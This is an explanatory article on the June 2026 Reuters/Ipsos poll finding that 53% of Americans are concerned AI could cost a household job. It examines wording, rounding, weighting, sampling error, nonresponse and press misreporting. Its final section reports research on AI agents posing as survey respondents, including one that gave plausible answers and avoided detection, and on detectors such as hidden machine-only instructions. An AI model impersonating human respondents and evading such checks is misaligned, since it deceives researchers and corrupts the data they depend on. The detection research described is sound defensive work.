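# The June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI and job losses

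## What the poll was and when it was taken

The June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll was a national survey of 4,531 U.S. adults. The polling company Ipsos ran it online from June 3 to June 8 in partnership with the news agency Reuters. A small part of the survey dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). In the result that made headlines, 53% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Another 37% said they were not concerned, and 10% were unsure or skipped the question. This concern, whether for one's own job or a household member's, can be called household job concern. Reuters published the figures on June 10 in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026).

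### Reuters, Ipsos and their polls

Reuters is an international news agency that sells its reports to other outlets, so its stories on this poll also ran in a Malaysian newspaper, on a Toronto news channel's website and on a Canadian oil industry site. Ipsos is a market research company founded in France in 1975 and listed on the Paris stock exchange since 1999. Ipsos (2026) said in its June 8 release that it had nearly 20,000 employees in 90 markets. Ipsos did the interviewing and statistical work, and Reuters journalists wrote the news stories.

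Reuters and Ipsos often poll together, sometimes more than once in a fortnight. Four days after this survey closed, they were polling again, this time about the health of American democracy, and Ipsos published the results as *Two in three Americans say U.S. democracy is in danger of failing* (2026). The survey of June 3-8 was what Ipsos calls a "Large Issue Poll", which has more respondents than its regular political poll. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,557 people for a Large Issue Poll in April, compared with 1,262 for the regular poll of June 18-22. The larger sample makes the results more precise and includes enough Democrats, Republicans and independents to report each group separately.

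Respondents came from KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel. The pollster recruits the members of this standing group by random selection rather than letting anyone volunteer online.

### A long political survey with some AI questions in it

The poll was mostly about politics. Ipsos (2026) published the fullest account of the questionnaire on June 12. In the order printed there, the survey began with voter registration and approval of President Donald Trump, then covered his handling of nine issues, opinions of politicians, the coming congressional elections, and the war with Iran. Ipsos next asked about the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the accused sex trafficker who died in 2019, and then about NASA, mining on the moon, and whether people would buy stock in the rocket company SpaceX. Questions about data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, came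 after these and were followed by the questions about AI itself. Near the end, Ipsos asked about a mixed martial arts event planned for the White House lawn.

A survey that advertises a single subject tends to draw people who already care about it, and a mixed survey like this one reduces that risk. But it also means that people came to the AI questions with other subjects on their minds. If the questionnaire ran in its printed order, they had just spent several minutes on questions about a war, rising prices, whether the government was hiding information, and whether they wanted a data center near their home. In the notes to its own July poll, Fox News (2026) warned that the wording and order of questions can influence results, in addition to sampling error. Nobody can tell from the published results how much the order mattered here, or in which direction, because they include no second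 group that was asked the AI questions first.

Reuters and Ipsos released the findings in stages, which explains why accounts of the same poll seem to be about different things:

| Date | What came out |
|---|---|
| June 8 | Trump's approval rating, Iran, gasoline prices, voting intentions |
| June 10 | Worry about AI and jobs; the Epstein files |
| June 11 | Data centers and electricity prices; SpaceX and NASA |
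| June 12 | A fuller set of questions and results |

The first story, which CP24 ran in Canada as *What is Trump's approval rating?* (2026), did not mention AI. Its main finding was that 35% of respondents approved of Trump's performance. The AI results came out on June 10, the same day as Reuters' *Few Americans see Trump administration delivering justice in Epstein cases* (2026). Results from the space questions appeared a day later in Reuters' *On brink of IPO, Musk's SpaceX already a household name* (2026).

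Slightly more respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive than that it would eliminate jobs in some professions, but the two results were released a day apart. Ipsos (2026) held back the electricity question from the June 10 version, so the most common AI worry in that version was job losses, at 75%. Reuters (2026) reported the electricity figure, 77%, on June 11 in a story about data centers.

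### Four terms from polling

A *topline* is the primary record of a poll, in which the pollster publishes the wording of each question and the percentage of people who gave each answer. News stories select from it and often shorten it. Reuters, for instance, left the exact wording of the household question out of its June 10 story and wrote in the headline that Americans "fear" the loss of work. The question in the topline is how "concerned" people are, a milder word that includes milder feelings.

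A *net* is the combined total for neighboring answers. Ipsos let people say that they were very concerned, somewhat concerned, not very concerned or not at all concerned, and the 53% is the net of "very" and "somewhat". This net puts people with a passing unease in the same group as people who expect to lose their jobs soon. A net can also differ from the sum of its printed parts. On Trump's handling of the economy, 11% of respondents strongly approved and 17% somewhat approved, but the printed net is 29%. Ipsos rounds to whole numbers, and fractions dropped from the separate answers can add up in the total. Fox News includes the same caution about its own totals.

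*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If too few young adults answer a survey, for example, the pollster counts each one who did as somewhat more than one person, and counts each person from an overrepresented group as somewhat less. Ipsos weighted this poll on traits such as age, education, household income and region, and also on how people had voted in 2024 and which party they identified with. The 53% is therefore an estimate for American adults rather than the unweighted share of the 4,531 people who took part. Weighting can make the sample match the population on traits the pollster has measured, but it doesn't guarantee a match on other traits.

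The *margin of error* is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would move a result 95 times in 100. If Ipsos had drawn its sample many times by the same method, it would have reached somewhat different people each time, and the percentages would have varied a little. Ipsos put the margin at 1.5 percentage points in either direction for all adults in this poll, and at 2.8 for the smaller poll of June 18-22. Reuters's stories give it as 2 points for the larger poll, which is evidently the same figure rounded to a whole number. The margin doesn't include other errors, such as those caused by a question that people misunderstood or a type of person who never answers surveys, which could throw a result off by more than 1.5 points.

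### The moment

The interviews took place during a period of bad publicity for AI. Reuters's story on the poll cited what it called a wave of AI-related job cuts at major companies and gave the example of Intuit, a software firm that had told its staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its workforce worldwide. That same month, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he discussed the impact of AI at their graduation ceremony. Politicians and Pope Leo XIV had also issued warnings about the technology.

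The midterm elections, which would decide control of Congress, were also due that year, on November 3. AI had become a campaign issue, mainly because of data centers. The Trump administration wanted AI to develop fast, citing competition from China, and had told federal agencies to speed up permits for the infrastructure. Some Democratic candidates were campaigning on the risk that data centers would raise electricity bills. According to Reuters, fourteen states had considered or were considering a halt to new data center projects.

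Money was tight for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil trade, had largely stopped, and the average price of gasoline had been above $4 a gallon for more than two months. In the same survey, 59% of respondents expected gasoline prices to get worse over the next year, and only 22% approved of Trump's handling of their cost of living. People who are anxious about their household budget may well be more likely to say they are concerned about any threat to their income, including AI. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat the 53% as a measure only of what Americans think about AI.

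Yet Reuters noted "strong job gains in recent months" and wrote that it remained to be seen whether the job market as a whole would suffer. Konduparty (2026), reporting on the poll for the American Bazaar, a news site, cited the latest official figures, which showed that the country had added 172,000 jobs in May while unemployment held steady.

### Fear, stated reason and measured loss

Half the country was worried about AI and job losses, companies were mentioning AI as they cut staff, and the number of jobs was rising. These can all be true because people's fears, employers' stated reasons and measured job losses are different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

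Ipsos needed a sound sample and a clear question to establish that 53% of American adults are concerned. It didn't need to know anything about the labor market, and for the same reason the result is little evidence about the labor market. People can worry about a job that is safe, or feel no concern the week before a layoff. The household question also asks people to consider the jobs of everyone they live with, and they may have only a rough idea of what a parent's or spouse's job involves. The 53% is not a forecast either, because a person can reasonably be concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough.

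An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer gave AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. The announcement shows what reason the employer gave, but employers have an interest in how their reasons sound. A company might prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing than that sales are poor, and another might keep quiet about AI to avoid alarming the remaining staff. Even when a company does mention AI, the connection can be loose. Reuters reported that Intuit wanted to streamline its operations and sharpen its focus on its key bets, including its AI efforts. The phrase "AI-related job cuts" covers both cuts made to concentrate on AI products and cuts made because software now does the employees' work.

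A measured job loss is a change in the number of people at work, based on employers' payroll records and on surveys that ask people whether they have a job. These counts are much firmer, but the cause is harder to see, because a payroll total falls by one whether the job was lost to AI, a lost contract or the price of fuel. To trace a loss to AI, economists have to make a comparison, for example between AI-exposed occupations (those in which AI could do, or already does, a large share of the tasks) and occupations in which it can do little. The 172,000 jobs added in May are a national total of gains minus losses, so there could have been heavy losses in particular lines of work. Some losses also never appear in layoff announcements, such as when a firm finds it can manage without replacing a clerk who retires.

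The three are hard to separate in one person's life. Reuters spoke to Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost work writing letters to government officials in support of particular policies. Schalhoub suspected that the rise of AI had played a part. That suspicion may be well founded, but Reuters reported no explanation from whoever had been paying for the letters.

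## What people were asked and what they answered

Ipsos asked about job losses in respondents' households as part of a grid, a block of survey items that share an opening question and a set of answers. The opening question was "How concerned are you, if at all, with the following?" The household item began "The possibility that Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and ended "will put me or someone in my household out of work". Respondents could choose one of four levels of concern or say they were not sure. The other items were about electricity prices, jobs in some professions, and the increased use of AI.

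| Answer | AI could make electricity more expensive | AI will eliminate jobs in some professions | Increased use of AI | AI will put me or someone in my household out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 48% | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Somewhat concerned | 28% | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 13% | 13% | 22% |
| Not at all concerned | 3% | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
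| Skipped | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Concerned (net) | 77% | 75% | 73% | 53% |
| Not concerned (net) | 12% | 17% | 18% | 37% |

Respondents were more divided about their own household than about any other item in the grid, with at least 15% choosing each of the four levels of concern. By contrast, nearly half were very concerned about electricity prices and only 3% were not concerned at all.

Nearly half of the 53% chose the milder answer, "somewhat concerned". Concern about electricity was more common and stronger. More than six in ten of the people concerned about it were very concerned.

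### Why 27 and 25 make 53

The shares who were very and somewhat concerned about their household add up to 52%, but the published total is 53%, evidently because of rounding, as with the figures on Trump's handling of the economy. For example, 27.4% and 25.4% would be printed as 27% and 25%, but their sum, 52.8%, would round to 53%.

Two shares that round to 27% and 25% must add up to less than 53%, and a net that rounds to 53% must be at least 52.5%, so the real total was between 52.5% and 53%. Among respondents who were neither Democrats nor Republicans, the same rounded shares gave a net of 51% because both had been rounded up. These rounding differences are smaller than the poll's margin of error and don't change the finding.

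### Other people's jobs and one's own household

The share of people who were concerned was 22 points lower for their own household than for "some professions". The two unconcerned answers made up almost all of the difference, rising from a combined 17% to 37%, while the share who were not sure rose by only one point.

So at least 22% of adults were concerned about jobs in some professions but not about their own household. Ipsos didn't publish how many people gave each combination of answers, so the share could be higher. It probably isn't much higher, because anyone who fears that AI will take a household member's job has reason to expect losses in that person's profession.

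People can expect AI to eliminate jobs in some professions without feeling threatened themselves. A nurse married to an electrician might expect translators or call center staff to lose work, and some households have no job to lose. Some people may be underestimating their own risk, but the answers can be explained without assuming that. The drop also appeared in every political group that Ipsos reported, at 23 points among Democrats, 25 among Republicans and 19 among everyone else. Many people separated the threat to the economy from the threat to their home, so the 75% is a poor measure of how insecure Americans feel about their own income.

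The electricity result fits this reading. Nearly every household pays for electricity, so people could expect to pay more even if they didn't work in a vulnerable profession.

Some people were concerned about AI but still thought its rapid growth was mainly good for the country. Ipsos asked how well various statements described people's own views. One statement was that rapid growth in the use of AI is mainly good for the country, and 36% said it described their views at least somewhat well. Most of them (26% of adults) answered "somewhat well", and about 9% chose something stronger. Another 61% answered "not too well" or "not at all well". Separately, 73% were concerned about the increased use of AI. The 36% and the 73% add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of adults must have held both views.

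### What the question left open

The household question was about a "possibility", so people could be concerned because they thought job loss was likely or because it would be terrible if it happened. A copywriter might expect to be replaced within a year but have savings and a spouse with a secure job. A single parent with a mortgage might see only a one in fifty chance of losing their job and still dread it. Both could answer "somewhat concerned", and the results wouldn't show the difference.

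People answer very differently when they have to make a forecast about one job. Three days after this poll closed, Ipsos began a survey of the U.S. labor force for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, using the same panel. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 6% of employed people said that AI would replace their job, although 67% of all respondents expected AI in workplaces to make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. Employed respondents had to choose one of five statements, which were that AI would replace their job, improve it, worsen it in one of two ways, or not affect it. Someone who worries about being replaced but thinks it unlikely would have picked one of the other four, so the 6% doesn't contradict the 53%.

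The household item had no time limit either. A respondent could have been thinking of next month, or of a teenager's prospects in the 2040s. Elsewhere in the poll, Ipsos set a period when it asked about gasoline prices "over the next year". In the labor force survey, Ipsos asked employed people how likely they were to be laid off from their current job in the next three months. Because that question covers one specific event and a fixed period, the answers could later be compared with what happened. The answers of the 53% can't be checked this way, because they didn't predict a specific event by a particular date.

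The item also covered both "me" and "someone in my household", and it's impossible to tell from the answers which of them a person had in mind. More people will usually express concern about their household than about their own job, because a household question covers more jobs. Suppose three in ten jobs worry the people in the worker's household, and these jobs are spread at random. Someone in a household with one worker then has a 30% chance of having a job to worry about. With two workers the chance is 51%, because the chance that neither job is a worry is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Real worries aren't spread at random, since couples often have similar educations and follow the same news. This makes the true effect smaller, but it will still raise the figure.

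Questions about the respondent's own job have produced both lower and higher figures. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reported that roughly 70% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs, in a survey that ended the day after the Reuters/Ipsos poll began. It would be odd for more people to worry about their own job than about all the jobs in their household, which include their own. The Center Square titled its chart "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", so the pollster may have asked about workers in general, in which case the 70% should be compared with the 75% for some professions.

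Ipsos surveyed adults of all ages, whether or not they worked. One respondent Reuters quoted on data centers, Loren Smith of South Bend, Indiana, was a 72-year-old retiree. Retired people who live alone have no job to lose and nobody at home who could lose one, but the grid had no "does not apply" answer. They could choose "not at all concerned" or "not sure", or skip the item. Some may have answered with grown children in mind, although the question didn't cover relatives who live elsewhere.

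The 53% is therefore a share of all adults, not just workers. If many people without a worker at home gave one of the unconcerned answers, concern in working households was higher than 53%. However, Reuters reported that concern was fairly even across age groups. This is a little surprising, since older people are less likely to have a job, and it may mean that some respondents were expressing a general unease about AI and work. The evidence for this is weak, because neither Reuters nor Ipsos published the figures by age, and many people in their sixties still work or live with someone who does.

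### Question order and answer format

If the interview followed the printed order, people answered the data center questions just before the grid on concerns. In those questions, 57% opposed having a data center in their own community. Ipsos then asked about statements on AI and data centers, and most people said the one about rapid AI growth didn't describe their views. Many respondents had therefore just expressed a negative opinion connected with AI when they reached the job items, and they may have wanted to be consistent. The earlier questions could also have had the opposite effect, by making electricity and land seem like the real problems with AI and jobs a lesser one.

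Order could have mattered within the grid too. The household item has a lower number than the item on some professions. Someone who has just expressed concern about some professions may go on to consider whether anyone at home belongs to one. Pollsters can average out such effects by rotating items, or showing them in a different order to different people. Ipsos didn't state in the topline whether it rotated these items, and its summary table doesn't show the order in which people saw them because it ranks them by result.

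Two of the data center questions give a sense of how far wording and answer format can move a result, since the same 4,531 people answered both:

| What Ipsos asked about | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of new data centers in the U.S. | 21% | 44% | 32% |
| Building them at a rapid pace is mainly good for the country | 33% | 64% | not offered |

Support was 12 points higher for building data centers rapidly than for building new ones at all, even though rapid building is the stronger proposal. This is probably because people without a firm view could choose "neither support nor oppose" on new data centers, while on rapid building they had to say how well a statement described their views. Most people who accepted the statement said it described their views only "somewhat well".

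The household question had no neutral answer either. People without strong feelings had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned", unless they said they weren't sure. Together these two answers drew 47% of respondents. Since one counts as concerned and the other as not concerned, a slightly different wording could have moved many of these people from one group to the other and changed the headline to "four in ten" or "six in ten". The shares at the two ends of the scale, 27% very concerned and 15% not at all concerned, are probably less sensitive to wording.

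Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% were concerned in August 2025 about AI putting "too many people out of work permanently". In June 2026, 75% were concerned about job losses in some professions, a much less serious prospect. The similar shares suggest that many people respond to the general subject of AI and jobs rather than to the exact degree of harm in the question, although opinion may also have shifted in the ten months between the polls.

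Ipsos didn't publish all the questions it asked. Its June 10 release left out everything after the job items, starting with question TM3429Y26. Two days later it released the last part of the survey, on sports and the White House fight, but still withheld a block that began with TM3429Y26 and ended with TM1154Y17. The last two digits seem to give the year Ipsos first used a question. For instance, the number of the item on the increased use of AI ends in Y23, and Reuters compared its result with one from 2023. If that is right, the withheld block includes at least one new question and one from 2017. No later release of the block has been found, and its subject is unknown. If it came after the job items in the interview, as its place in the topline suggests, it can't have influenced the answers to them.

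### Errors in the press coverage

Reuters wrote that some 37% of respondents "did not worry about this at all", but that figure combines the 15% who chose "not at all concerned" with the 22% who chose "not very concerned". The wording more than doubled the share of people with no worry. Other outlets repeated the mistake, including the technology site Techstrong.ai, which wrote in *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises* that 37% of respondents reported "no such concern", and the financial news company Benzinga, which said in a video that they had "no such worry". It would be just as wrong to count "not very concerned" as mild worry and report that three quarters of Americans are worried, because in ordinary speech the phrase often means that someone isn't bothered.

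Several headlines did not mention that the question also covered other people in the household, including Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI* (2026) and The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation gave the household wording correctly in its first sentence, but people who saw only the headline would have thought the 53% were all afraid for their own jobs. The 53% also includes people who worry only about someone they live with, such as a retired mother worried about her son's job.

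Particle.news' *Majority of Americans Say AI Could Cost a Household Member Their Job* makes a subtler error by presenting concern as an opinion about what could happen. Ipsos didn't ask whether AI could cost a household member their job. Many people who are not very concerned might agree that it could, so the share who would say so may well be higher than 53%. The share who expect it to happen may be much lower.

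Some coverage of the electricity and data center results was also imprecise. Reuters reported that "similar shares" of Republicans, Democrats and independents worried about electricity prices, but the figures were 76%, 84% and 72%, and the 12-point gap between Democrats and independents is too large to be due to chance. Reuters also wrote that just 14% were okay with a data center near them, but 14% was the share who supported one. Another 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and many of them would presumably be okay with it. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* made a smaller error, giving June 9 as the last day of the survey instead of June 8.

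Ipsos made the same kind of mistake as Reuters had made with the 37%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 overview of its AI research, Ipsos wrote that 44% of Americans "strongly oppose" data centers. The 44% combines strong and moderate opposition, as Ipsos correctly stated higher up on the same page, and only 24% were strongly opposed.

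## How the sample was drawn and what the margin of error covers

Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people to represent all American adults. How well they do so depends mostly on how Ipsos recruited them and on who declined to take part. The published margin of error of 1.5 percentage points covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a sample instead of every adult.

### From a postal address to a completed survey

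Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel members by drawing addresses at random from the U.S. Postal Service's list of residential addresses. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics*, households that rarely join or soon leave have a higher chance of being selected, such as Hispanic households and those with young adults or people with less education.

The chosen households get a letter with a dollar in cash. They can accept by mailing back a form, calling a toll-free number or going to a website, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), which described an earlier survey on the panel. Ipsos (2021) said it sends a reminder letter to households that don't reply and calls them if it has a phone number. Homes without internet access get a free tablet and a data plan.

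The panel had 61,073 active members in an average month of 2025, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026). To choose people for a survey, Ipsos gives every member a weight so that the weighted panel matches the adult population. It then selects members with chances proportional to their weights. For example, if renters made up 34% of adults but only 17% of the panel, each renter would have twice the average chance of selection. The people selected therefore resemble the adult population before anyone responds.

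Ipsos invites selected members by email. In *Militancy in the military*, a study of support for political violence that used the same panel, people who hadn't answered after three days got reminders by email and telephone. Ipsos (2026) reported that 69% of the members invited to a general survey in October 2025 completed it (5,357 of 7,730). It didn't state in the topline how many people it invited in June, but at the same rate it would have needed to invite about 6,500, or roughly one in nine active members. Respondents took the June survey online and in English.

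### Weighting, with an example

Some kinds of people ignore more invitations than others. At a conference in February, Ipsos (2026) reported that young adults, people with less education and people who aren't White answer less often and leave the panel at a higher rate. After the June interviews, Ipsos corrected for such gaps by weighting on these traits:

| Trait | Groups |
|---|---|
| Gender by age | Men and women aged 18-29, 30-44, 45-59, and 60 or over |
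| Race and ethnicity | White, Black, Hispanic, other, two or more races |
| Education | Five levels, from people who didn't finish high school to those with at least a master's degree |
| Region | Northeast, Midwest, South, West |
| Metropolitan status | Metropolitan, non-metropolitan |
| Household income | Six bands, from under $25,000 to $150,000 or more |
| 2024 vote | Trump, Harris, another candidate, did not vote |
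| Party identification | Democrat, leans Democratic, Republican, leans Republican, independent or something else |

Ipsos took its demographic targets from the March 2025 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. There is no official count of party identification, so Ipsos used a 2025 Pew Research Center survey and adjusted it for changes since then among its own panelists.

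To illustrate weighting, suppose 100 people answer a survey, 60 from metropolitan areas and 40 from elsewhere, although 80% of the population is metropolitan. If 36 of the metropolitan respondents and 16 of the others are concerned about something, the unweighted result is 52%. To correct the proportions, the pollster counts each metropolitan respondent as 80/60, or 1.33 people, and each of the others as 20/40, or half a person. The 36 then count as 48 and the 16 as 8, so the weighted result is 56%. To weight on many traits, pollsters adjust for one at a time and repeat the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

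The percentage changed only because the two groups gave different answers. Weighting assumes that the non-metropolitan people who didn't respond would have answered like those who did, and it provides no way to check this.

The party balance of the June sample, at least, needed little correction. Combining the results for the 1,338 Democrats, 1,463 Republicans and 1,730 others in proportion to their unweighted numbers puts the share concerned about jobs in their household at 52.7%, which also rounds to 53%.

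The final weighting did not include employment status, type of work, household size or marital status, though Ipsos normally considers the last two when it sets the chances of selection. Because the question covered everyone in the household, the 53% would probably be a little too high if people in large households were more willing to answer than people living alone.

### Where the 1.5 points come from

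Two numbers in the topline, the sample size and a "design effect" of 1.05, are enough to reproduce the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.05 / 4,531) = 0.0149, or 1.5 percentage points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the share of people who give a particular answer multiplied by the share who don't. Pollsters assume an even split because it produces the largest margin, so the published figure is large enough for every question put to the whole sample. The margin on the 15% figure for people who were not at all concerned about their household is smaller, at 1.1 points. The square root gives the standard error, a measure of how far results typically vary from sample to sample, and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the average.

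The design effect measures how much precision a sample loses to weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more on those few people and becomes less stable. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had a design effect of 1.05, so its 4,531 weighted interviews are about as informative as 4,315 from a simple random sample. A January 2026 survey on AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the research organization NORC, had 1,144 interviews and a design effect of 1.81. Its margin of error was 3.9 points, about what 630 interviews would give in a simple random sample. The Ipsos design effect is low because Ipsos does most of the balancing when it selects people.

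Reuters's stories give the margin of error as 2 points. That figure must have been rounded from 1.5, which was itself rounded from 1.49, because rounding 1.49 directly would have given 1. The 2-point figure overstates the sampling error by about a third, which errs on the side of caution.

The share of respondents concerned about jobs in their household was at least 52.5% before rounding, so the low end of its margin of error is about 51%. The majority is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in drawing the sample. But a 95% confidence level allows one result in twenty to fall outside its margin of error, and the topline contains hundreds of percentages.

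### Comparing two groups

Smaller groups have larger margins, and Ipsos gives 2.7 points for Democrats, 2.6 for Republicans and 2.4 for everyone else. To test a difference between two groups, square their margins, add the squares and take the square root:

√(2.7² + 2.6²) = 3.7 percentage points

Among Democrats, 61% were concerned about jobs in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans. That 14-point gap is almost four times the 3.7-point margin of error for the difference between the parties, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The gap on regular AI use was only 3 points, with 41% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats saying it described them at least somewhat well. This is within the margin, so the two parties may not differ at all.

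The difference between Republicans and the third group on household job concern is less clear. They were 4 points apart, at 47% and 51%, and the margin of error for that difference is 3.5 points. But both percentages are rounded, so the gap in the sample could have been anything from 3 to 5 points, which means it could be within the margin.

Using the 1.5-point margin for such comparisons would make chance differences look real. Adding the two groups' margins, which gives 5.3 points for Democrats and Republicans, is too strict, because both results would rarely be off by their full margins in opposite directions. The formula doesn't work for two answers from the same people, such as the 77% concerned about electricity prices and the 75% concerned about jobs in some professions. The margin for that difference depends on how many people answered the two items differently, which Ipsos didn't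 publish.

### People who never joined or never answered

Most people Ipsos invites to join the panel never do. The Federal Reserve's *Description of the Survey* gives the figures for its 2025 survey of household finances on KnowledgePanel. Of the people contacted about joining the panel, 9.1% agreed, and 62.4% of those completed a first questionnaire and became members. Of the members selected for the survey, 73.2% completed it. The response rate over all stages was 4.1%. Rates this low are not unusual. In a summer 2025 survey for the CDC, the federal public health agency, two commercial panels had rates of 13.3% and 3.8%.

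A low response rate does not bias a poll if nonrespondents would have given the same answers as respondents. The error in an unweighted result equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers. With 96% not responding, a difference of 5 points produces an error of 4.8 points, more than three times the published margin. Weighting removes only the part of the difference that comes from traits such as age or education.

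A survey with a higher response rate can still be inaccurate. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) report in *Public opinion trends in American society* that the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, had a 33% response rate for its face-to-face interviews in 2024 but still missed the presidential vote by about 5.7 points. One reason they give is that Trump supporters are less likely to agree to take this kind of survey.

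Ipsos dealt with that problem by weighting on the 2024 vote, but it couldn't weight on everything that might link refusing to join with worry about AI. Druckman and colleagues suggest that people who turn down surveys may have less trust in institutions. Such people might also be more suspicious of AI, in which case 53% would be too low. People in insecure jobs might be especially drawn to the small rewards for taking surveys, which would make the figure too high. These are guesses, and the published results don't show which effect is larger.

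Some studies have looked at people who declined to join KnowledgePanel. In one that Ipsos cites, interviewers telephoned more than 600 of them and found no significant differences from members on risk factors for alcohol dependence. The result is mildly reassuring, but the study dates from 2007 or earlier and was not about technology or work.

### Checks against known facts

Nobody knows the true level of household job concern, but Ipsos can test its panel on questions with known answers. In *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026) report on six test surveys they ran in the second half of 2025, each with 1,812 to 2,509 respondents. They compared the results with large government surveys on subjects such as housing, cars, health and volunteering. The average error was 2.14 to 2.40 points, depending on how they selected and weighted the sample.

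All five researchers worked for Ipsos, which sells access to the panel. Even so, the result is less favorable than it looks, because chance alone would produce an average error of less than 1 point in samples of this size. Most of the error must have come from other causes, such as who took part and how they understood the questions.

The researchers also found that adding either more detailed party groups or the 2024 vote didn't seem to increase the error, but adding both might. The June poll used both in its weighting. Any increase is probably small, since no combination they tested had an average error above 2.40.

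If the error in household job concern is like the errors in these tests and follows a bell curve, a 95% range would be about 5 points either way, putting the true figure between about 48% and 58%. This calculation is rough, because a survey may be more or less accurate about worries than about cars, but it makes "about half" a safer summary than "a majority".

Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, have generally done worse on such tests. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center (2023) put the same questions to three panels of each kind. It conducted 29,937 interviews in June and July 2021 and compared the results with government figures on 28 subjects. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability-based samples.

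In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by whether its respondents were randomly recruited. Both work for Verasight, a company that sells probability-based and opt-in surveys. Druckman and colleagues conclude that probability samples are usually more accurate, but acknowledge that opt-in polls did as well or better at forecasting the 2024 presidential vote.

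Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different questions. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, said in the center's *Q&A* that opt-in polls and polls with random recruitment may give similar results for all adults' opinions on subjects such as presidential approval. Opt-in polls have been wrong mainly about young adults and about rare behavior or beliefs. Household job concern is common among all adults, so a good opt-in poll with the same question might have produced a result close to 53%. Random recruitment probably matters more for small groups within the sample and for keeping out fraud.

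### Repeated surveys, language and careless answers

Members of KnowledgePanel take about three surveys a month, so someone who has belonged for two years may have taken around seventy. Being asked about AI several times could lead people to read about it or form an opinion they wouldn't otherwise have had. But 20,354 people joined the panel in 2025, equal to about a third of its average size. Druckman and colleagues note that people in probability panels tend to take fewer surveys than those in opt-in panels. None of this shows how much repeated questioning affected the answers about AI.

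Some groups are also reluctant to take surveys online, which is why Pew Research Center lets its own panelists answer by telephone. A free tablet gives people access to the survey but doesn't remove this reluctance. People who avoid screens probably use AI less than average, so the 40% figure for regular AI use may be a little high.

Although Ipsos recruits Spanish speakers, it ran this survey only in English. About 6% of the panel's active members in 2025 were in its Spanish-language group. If the survey left out 6% of adults, and their level of concern differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the national figure would change by 1.2 points. The effect on results for Hispanic respondents could be much larger. Weighting brings Hispanic adults up to their share of the population by giving more weight to those who answered in English.

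Careless answers seem to be rare in panels of this kind. Pew Research Center (2026) removed only two respondents from its probability panel after checking the data for a survey on views of China. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes a study by Pape and Price that found disengagement "far less prevalent in probability panels". In the June poll, concern about some professions was 22 points higher than concern about one's own household. Anyone clicking straight down a column would have given the same answer to both, so the gap suggests that many people read the items.

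Random clicking would also have little effect on this result. Someone who picks one of the four levels of concern at random has a 50% chance of counting as concerned, so even if 5% of respondents did this, the 53% would change by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random clicking would distort a small percentage much more, such as the 3% who were not at all concerned about electricity prices.

### Answers from AI

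A newer worry is that some survey answers don't come from people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent, a program that completes tasks by itself, and had it take surveys. It gave coherent, plausible answers and avoided detection.

How often AI agents answer online surveys is in dispute. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests and kept the five that worked best, which included checking for unnatural typing and hiding instructions that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people they watched take the survey in person failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. Some who failed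 may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these rates don't show exactly how many respondents were AI agents.

A study by Prolific staff and outside academics found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. They recruited only people with high approval ratings, which would lower these rates. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector.

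Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood treats different problems as one. They say a person who gets help from a chatbot, or gives an agent a link to a survey, is very different from an agent that joins a panel and stays in it undetected. The journal that published Westwood's work rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Still, the distinction is useful for judging KnowledgePanel, because an agent can't sign up for a panel that recruits by letter.

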